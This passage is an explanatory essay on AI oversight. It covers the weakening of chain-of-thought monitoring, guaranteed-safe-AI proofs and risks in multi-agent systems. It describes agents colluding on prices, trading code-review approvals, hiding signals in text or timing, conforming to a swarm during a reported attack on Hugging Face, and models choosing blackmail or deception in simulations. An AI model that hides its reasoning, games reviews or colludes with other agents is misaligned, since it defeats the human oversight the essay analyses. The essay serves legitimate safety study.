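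A language model's written reasoning resembles Cyc's chain of steps, but the resemblance is partly misleading. Cyc's chain was the computation that produced the answer, so it could not leave out a step on which the answer depended. A language model also computes a great deal inside the network for every word it writes, and it does not have to write all of this down. Its written reasoning is a reliable guide to how it reached an answer only if the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, and if the model does not adjust what it writes to suit a reader.

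Both conditions are getting weaker. A Chinese news report on AISI's research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the equivalent was at most about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the difference is large. A model can now do some of its planning without writing it down, whereas a monitor could previously have read that planning.

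On the second condition, OpenAI published a reassuring report in March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By November, its findings were less reassuring. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their chains of thought. They also found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, which is the main thing developers train them to do. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

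Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and neither is the same as deception. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors in some of the tests. The magazine also describes a possible remedy, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. But it needs more computing power to do so, which gives a company that answers millions of requests a strong reason to prefer shorter reasoning.

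AISI's own researchers are more worried than they were in the spring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), they report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitors can still read a model's actions, and researchers can still examine its neurons, so oversight does not depend on written reasoning alone. But the loss matters because the written reasoning was in plain language and took no extra work to obtain.

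### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about neural networks without having to interpret the networks' internals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes placing three components around an untrusted network. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

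Suppose a neural network decides every hour how much water to release from a reservoir. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most 2 metres an hour, and opening the gates can lower it by up to 3. The specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. If the level is 9 metres and the network proposes to lower it by 0.5, the worst case is 9 + 2 − 0.5 = 10.5 metres, so the verifier rejects the proposal. If the network proposes 1.5 metres, the worst case is 9.5, and the verifier accepts. Because the gates can always remove more water than comes in, a safe choice is available every hour, so the level will never pass 10 metres, even if nobody can interpret the network.

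Lean serves as the verifier in much the same way in mathematics. The reservoir's controller is also a hybrid system, but it uses logic for safety, not intelligence. The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to be a limit on the probability of harm. The period that limit covers matters, because a one-in-a-million chance of failure each hour adds up to almost 1 percent a year.

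The reservoir also shows how the approach can fail. In a storm worse than any on record, the water might rise by 4 metres in an hour, and the proof would still be correct but would not apply. Or the network might keep the level down by flooding the village below the dam, which the specification did not mention. Muehlhauser's essay quotes the computer scientist John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that a proof can be only as sound as "the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and possible hazards", and that every real system is to some extent open to events that nobody can list in advance. Hardware faults and user mistakes can also undo a guarantee about software.

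These objections get stronger as the system becomes more general. A world model for a reservoir takes only a few lines, but one for an AI that gives medical advice, writes software and negotiates contracts would have to cover biology, computers and people. Cyc's history suggests that all this would be hard to write down. The specification would be at least as hard to write. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it would have to include something like "the consequences are not harmful to humans", which brings back the problem of defining "harmful" for a program.

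Supporters can reply that people no longer have to write everything by hand. Language models can draft world models and specifications for people to check, and models that prove theorems mathematicians could not prove should be able to find many of the proofs a verifier needs. By 2026 this reply is convincing for the proofs, once the most obviously impractical part, but less so for the world models and specifications. A proof checker cannot establish whether a description of the world is accurate or whether a specification includes everything people care about. People would still have to check both, and a drafted world model could be a rule base of a million lines.

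The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow jobs with well-understood physics, such as running a reservoir or a power grid. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines directed by Dalrymple. General-purpose models do not yet have anything like a guarantee. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. OpenAI writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use, but according to Wang and colleagues, a core part of these is monitorability rather than proof.

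## Safety when intelligence is spread over many agents

Neuron descriptions, chain-of-thought monitors and safety cases mostly deal with one model at a time, so they could miss the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Whether such a group of agents would be safer or more dangerous than one equally capable model depends largely on how independent its members are.

### The arguments on each side

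Firms guard against theft by dividing jobs. One employee orders goods, another approves the invoice and a third pays it, so a thief needs two accomplices. The case for spreading intelligence over many agents applies the same idea:

1. No single agent needs all the permissions that a harmful plan would require.
2. Agents can check one another's work and refuse to go along with something wrong.
3. Agents coordinate through messages, which people can read.
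4. So a harmful plan would require several agents to fail at once, where people could see it.

Suppose each of three agents has a 1 in 100 chance of letting a fraudulent payment through. If their mistakes are independent, all three will let it through one time in a million. If they all make the same mistakes, it happens one time in a hundred, so three agents are no safer than one.

Critics reply that a group can do harm even if every member does its job. In a hospital, for example, one agent might summarise patients' records, another recommend drugs and a third order them. If the summary leaves out an old penicillin allergy because nobody asked about allergies, the second agent could recommend penicillin, the third could order it, and the patient could have a dangerous reaction. It would be hard to say which agent was at fault, a difficulty Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many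 hands".

Testing is harder too. An operator with 20 kinds of agent could form 15,504 different teams of five, and testing each kind alone covers none of them. A network might also gain abilities suddenly, for instance when someone introduces a better orchestrator, so a group that was harmless last week may no longer be. In their essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) conclude that building well-behaved models one by one is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world the agents share.

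### Collusion, cascades and shared bias

Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of people outside their group. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each lets an agent decide how many units to make every week. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units, and production costs nothing. If the agents compete, each does best by making 40 units, the price is $40 and each firm earns $1,600. If both cut output to 30 units, the price rises to $60 and each firm earns $1,800. The agents can reach this outcome without communicating, since each can learn that holding back this week leads the other to hold back next week.

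In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which language-model agents divided up markets or reduced competition without being told to. They call this "agentic alignment drift", because agents that seem well behaved alone can drift into a harmful arrangement together. Someone testing one of the pricing agents alone would find a program trying to make money for its firm, as its owner intended, even if one could object that an agent that ignores customers was never well behaved.

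A cascade is a mistake that spreads because agents copy earlier ones. Suppose agents judge in turn whether a file is safe, and each would be right 70 percent of the time by itself. Each sees the earlier verdicts and sensibly follows the majority once one side is two ahead. If the first two agents are both wrong, which happens 9 percent of the time, every later agent repeats their mistake. The wrong side can also get two ahead later on, so in total the group ends up wrong about 16 percent of the time, however large it is. A majority vote among 101 agents who had judged separately would almost never be wrong.

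Shared bias is a mistake that agents make because they have the same training or design. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. If a hundred copies of such an agent voted on where to go, they would all choose the end of the level, even though the coin was elsewhere.

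Keeping agents apart until each has reached its own answer prevents cascades, but it doesn't reduce shared bias, which can arise without communication. It also does little to prevent collusion when the agents can coordinate through prices, as in the market example.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that isolates agents' tendency to follow others. Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues published the experiment in Science Advances in 2026. They built groups of agents from ten models in the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents received a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing, and their instructions did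 not mention following the majority. Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and small differences could grow until the whole group agreed.

De Marzo told Öz that every model followed the same mathematical law, with only one number differing between them. The researchers call this number the majority force, and it measures how strongly the popular choice attracts an agent. The same pattern appears in a physics model of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another. In the textbook form of that model, the chance of choosing option A is

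1/(1 + e^(−2bm))

where b is the majority force and m is A's lead as a share of the group. This is the logistic function that the units of many neural networks use.

If 60 of 100 agents have chosen A, the lead is 20 percent and m is 0.2. With a majority force of 2, the next agent has a 69 percent chance of choosing A. Once 69 percent of the group has A, the chance rises to 82 percent, then to 93 percent, and nearly everyone ends up with A. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent has only a 55 percent chance of choosing A, which is below A's current share, so the lead shrinks. The threshold between these two outcomes is a majority force of 1. Argentine ants faced with two identical branches also turned a small early lead into a nearly unanimous choice.

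Agreement became extremely unlikely in groups larger than about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o, and around 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and if the trend has continued, current models could agree in much larger groups.

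De Marzo concludes that well-behaved agents can settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often it would cause harm. Neither option was right or wrong, so the agents had no reason to resist the majority. Agreeing on an arbitrary choice is also often useful, as when programmers settle on a file format. A better test would give each agent some evidence that the majority is wrong and measure how much it takes to make the agent dissent. The varying limits do show that testing a group of 20 may reveal little about a group of 200, even if every agent is the same.

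### Agents that organise themselves

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams, unprompted, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had sometimes trained its models to cooperate, so the teamwork had some basis in their training.

Three investigators working with the research nonprofit METR later studied the agents' records and found some evidence on whether agents check one another. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its chain of thought, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agent tried to delay, but was apparently then persuaded to do something that meant failing at its own task. This is one agent among many, and its written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour, but the case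 is consistent with an agent conforming despite having a reason to hold back.

Hugging Face ran its own nine-day experiment in November 2026, in which agents sent about 175,000 messages and got more than 8,500 changes accepted. Hugging Face reported that agents traded approvals. If two agents agree to approve each other's work, their changes can be approved without either agent reviewing the other's. This small-scale collusion defeats the second step in the case for groups, because the records include checks that did not happen. The number of accepted changes is therefore a poor measure of how much good work the agents did.

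The step about readable messages also looks weaker at this scale. At 20 seconds per message, reading 175,000 of them would take 972 hours, which would occupy 14 people for eight hours a day over nearly all of the nine days. The messages may also be hard to understand. David Rein, who works at METR but was not involved in its investigation, wrote that the July agents had developed their own dialect. Pierucci and colleagues add that agents can hide signals in harmless-looking text or in the timing of their actions. Readable messages still help, especially after something has gone wrong and people know what to look for, but they are less useful for stopping it while it happens.

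### Whether copies of a model can check each other

If agents send too many messages for people to read, other agents have to read them. Many groups consist of copies of one model, which makes them cheap to build and easy to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies may also have fewer conflicting aims. That helps them work together, but an agent is not much use as an auditor if it has the same aims as the agents it audits.

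Copies can be partly independent if they have different information. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried several kinds of reviewer for its agents' code. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, one reviewer received the full record of the agent's work, another only the finished output, and a third only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable. A reviewer that reads an agent's reasons may be persuaded by them, while one that sees only the output has to judge the code for itself. These results concern programming mistakes and may not carry over to agents that are trying to conceal something.

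Giving copies of a model different information doesn't remove a fault in the weights they share. One way to measure the problem is to plant known errors and record which ones each reviewer misses. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each of two reviewers misses 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 10 of the same errors. If both miss the same 90, the second reviewer has caught only 10 that the first missed, and further copies will probably add even less.

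METR's investigators faced this problem when they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search the records. They found it unreliable, but said that doing the analysis by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible". They noticed no case of the model lying to them, but admitted that they might have missed it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thought that future investigators probably would have one.

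Using a different developer's model as the checker should help, since it is less likely to have the same faults as the agents. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some biases. If the checker is weaker than the agents, they may be able to fool it, as Pierucci and colleagues warn. An operator may therefore have to choose between a capable checker that shares the agents' faults and a more independent one that is easier to deceive. Using both is better than using either alone, and people can concentrate on the cases where the two checkers disagree.

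### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They expect each layer to fail sometimes, but argue that the whole can still be robust if the failures are largely uncorrelated. Like the three agents handling a payment, the layers therefore need to be independent. If the agents, their monitor and the program that tests them against the standards are all copies of one model, one fault could get through several layers.

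The market rules would first insulate agents by having them work in an environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check actions such as payments before they affected anything outside. This part of the scheme is the most relevant to the July attack, because it limits what agents can reach, whatever they decide among themselves.

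Insulation is harder to maintain when the agents have to do useful work outside. The agents in Hugging Face's November experiment got a change accepted about every 90 seconds, day and night. A person could not check each one properly, and would probably start approving them without looking. Checking only payments, or only changes to important files, is more realistic, but then someone has to decide in advance which actions are important. In the hospital example, the summary that left out the allergy would not have seemed to need a check.

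The other market tools vary in usefulness. Reputation scores could steer work towards reliable agents, but if the scores depend on other agents' approvals, agents that trade approvals will also score well. Incentives are a poor fit for the convergence experiment because its agents gained nothing by agreeing, which left no profit to tax. Requiring each agent to commit to a choice before it sees the others' choices would work better there.

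Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast groups of agents gain new abilities and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This makes sense if a group becomes dangerous gradually, but it would give little warning if a new orchestrator suddenly made the network much more capable. Such clusters may also just be agents working together on an ordinary task.

### Roles, records and penalties

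Pierucci and colleagues build on this scheme with what they call institutional AI. They doubt that training and written instructions can make agents behave well, and cite simulations in which models chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that it broke the rules. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The graph is meant to make good behaviour an agent's best option, whatever its goals.

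Hugging Face's November experiment gives this approach some support, because externally enforced limits held better than instructions. An agent can ignore an instruction not to approve its own work, but it cannot get around a system that rejects such approvals. The system could also make it harder for agents to trade approvals by picking each reviewer at random. With 50 other agents to pick from, an agent's work would go to a partner it had made a deal with only 2 percent of the time. Random choice would not help if all the agents were too lenient, as copies of a lenient model would be.

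Clear roles also reduce the problem of many hands. When Cursor had agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file, they avoided hard problems and none took responsibility for them, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*. Separating planners from workers and adding a judge solved this. Cursor also tried an agent for quality control and conflict resolution, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed. Cursor's goal was to build a browser, not to make agents safe, but its choice shows that a company in a hurry may drop a check that slows work down.

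Penalties are the least certain part of the proposal. In the market with two sellers, each firm gains $200 a week when the agents hold back production. If a monitor catches them one week in four, a fine must exceed $800 to make this unprofitable. If they hide it well enough that the monitor catches them only one week in fifty, it must exceed $10,000. A fine also works only on an agent whose goals include making money, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves argue that models can develop goals their developers don't know about.

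They could answer that the threat of losing resources and permissions should deter nearly any agent, because almost any goal is easier to pursue with them. But in the July attack, some agents described themselves as "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm, and an agent that accepts its own failure for the sake of the group has little to fear from a penalty that falls on it alone. An operator could penalise or shut down the whole group instead, but then every member would have a reason to help cover up what the others had done.
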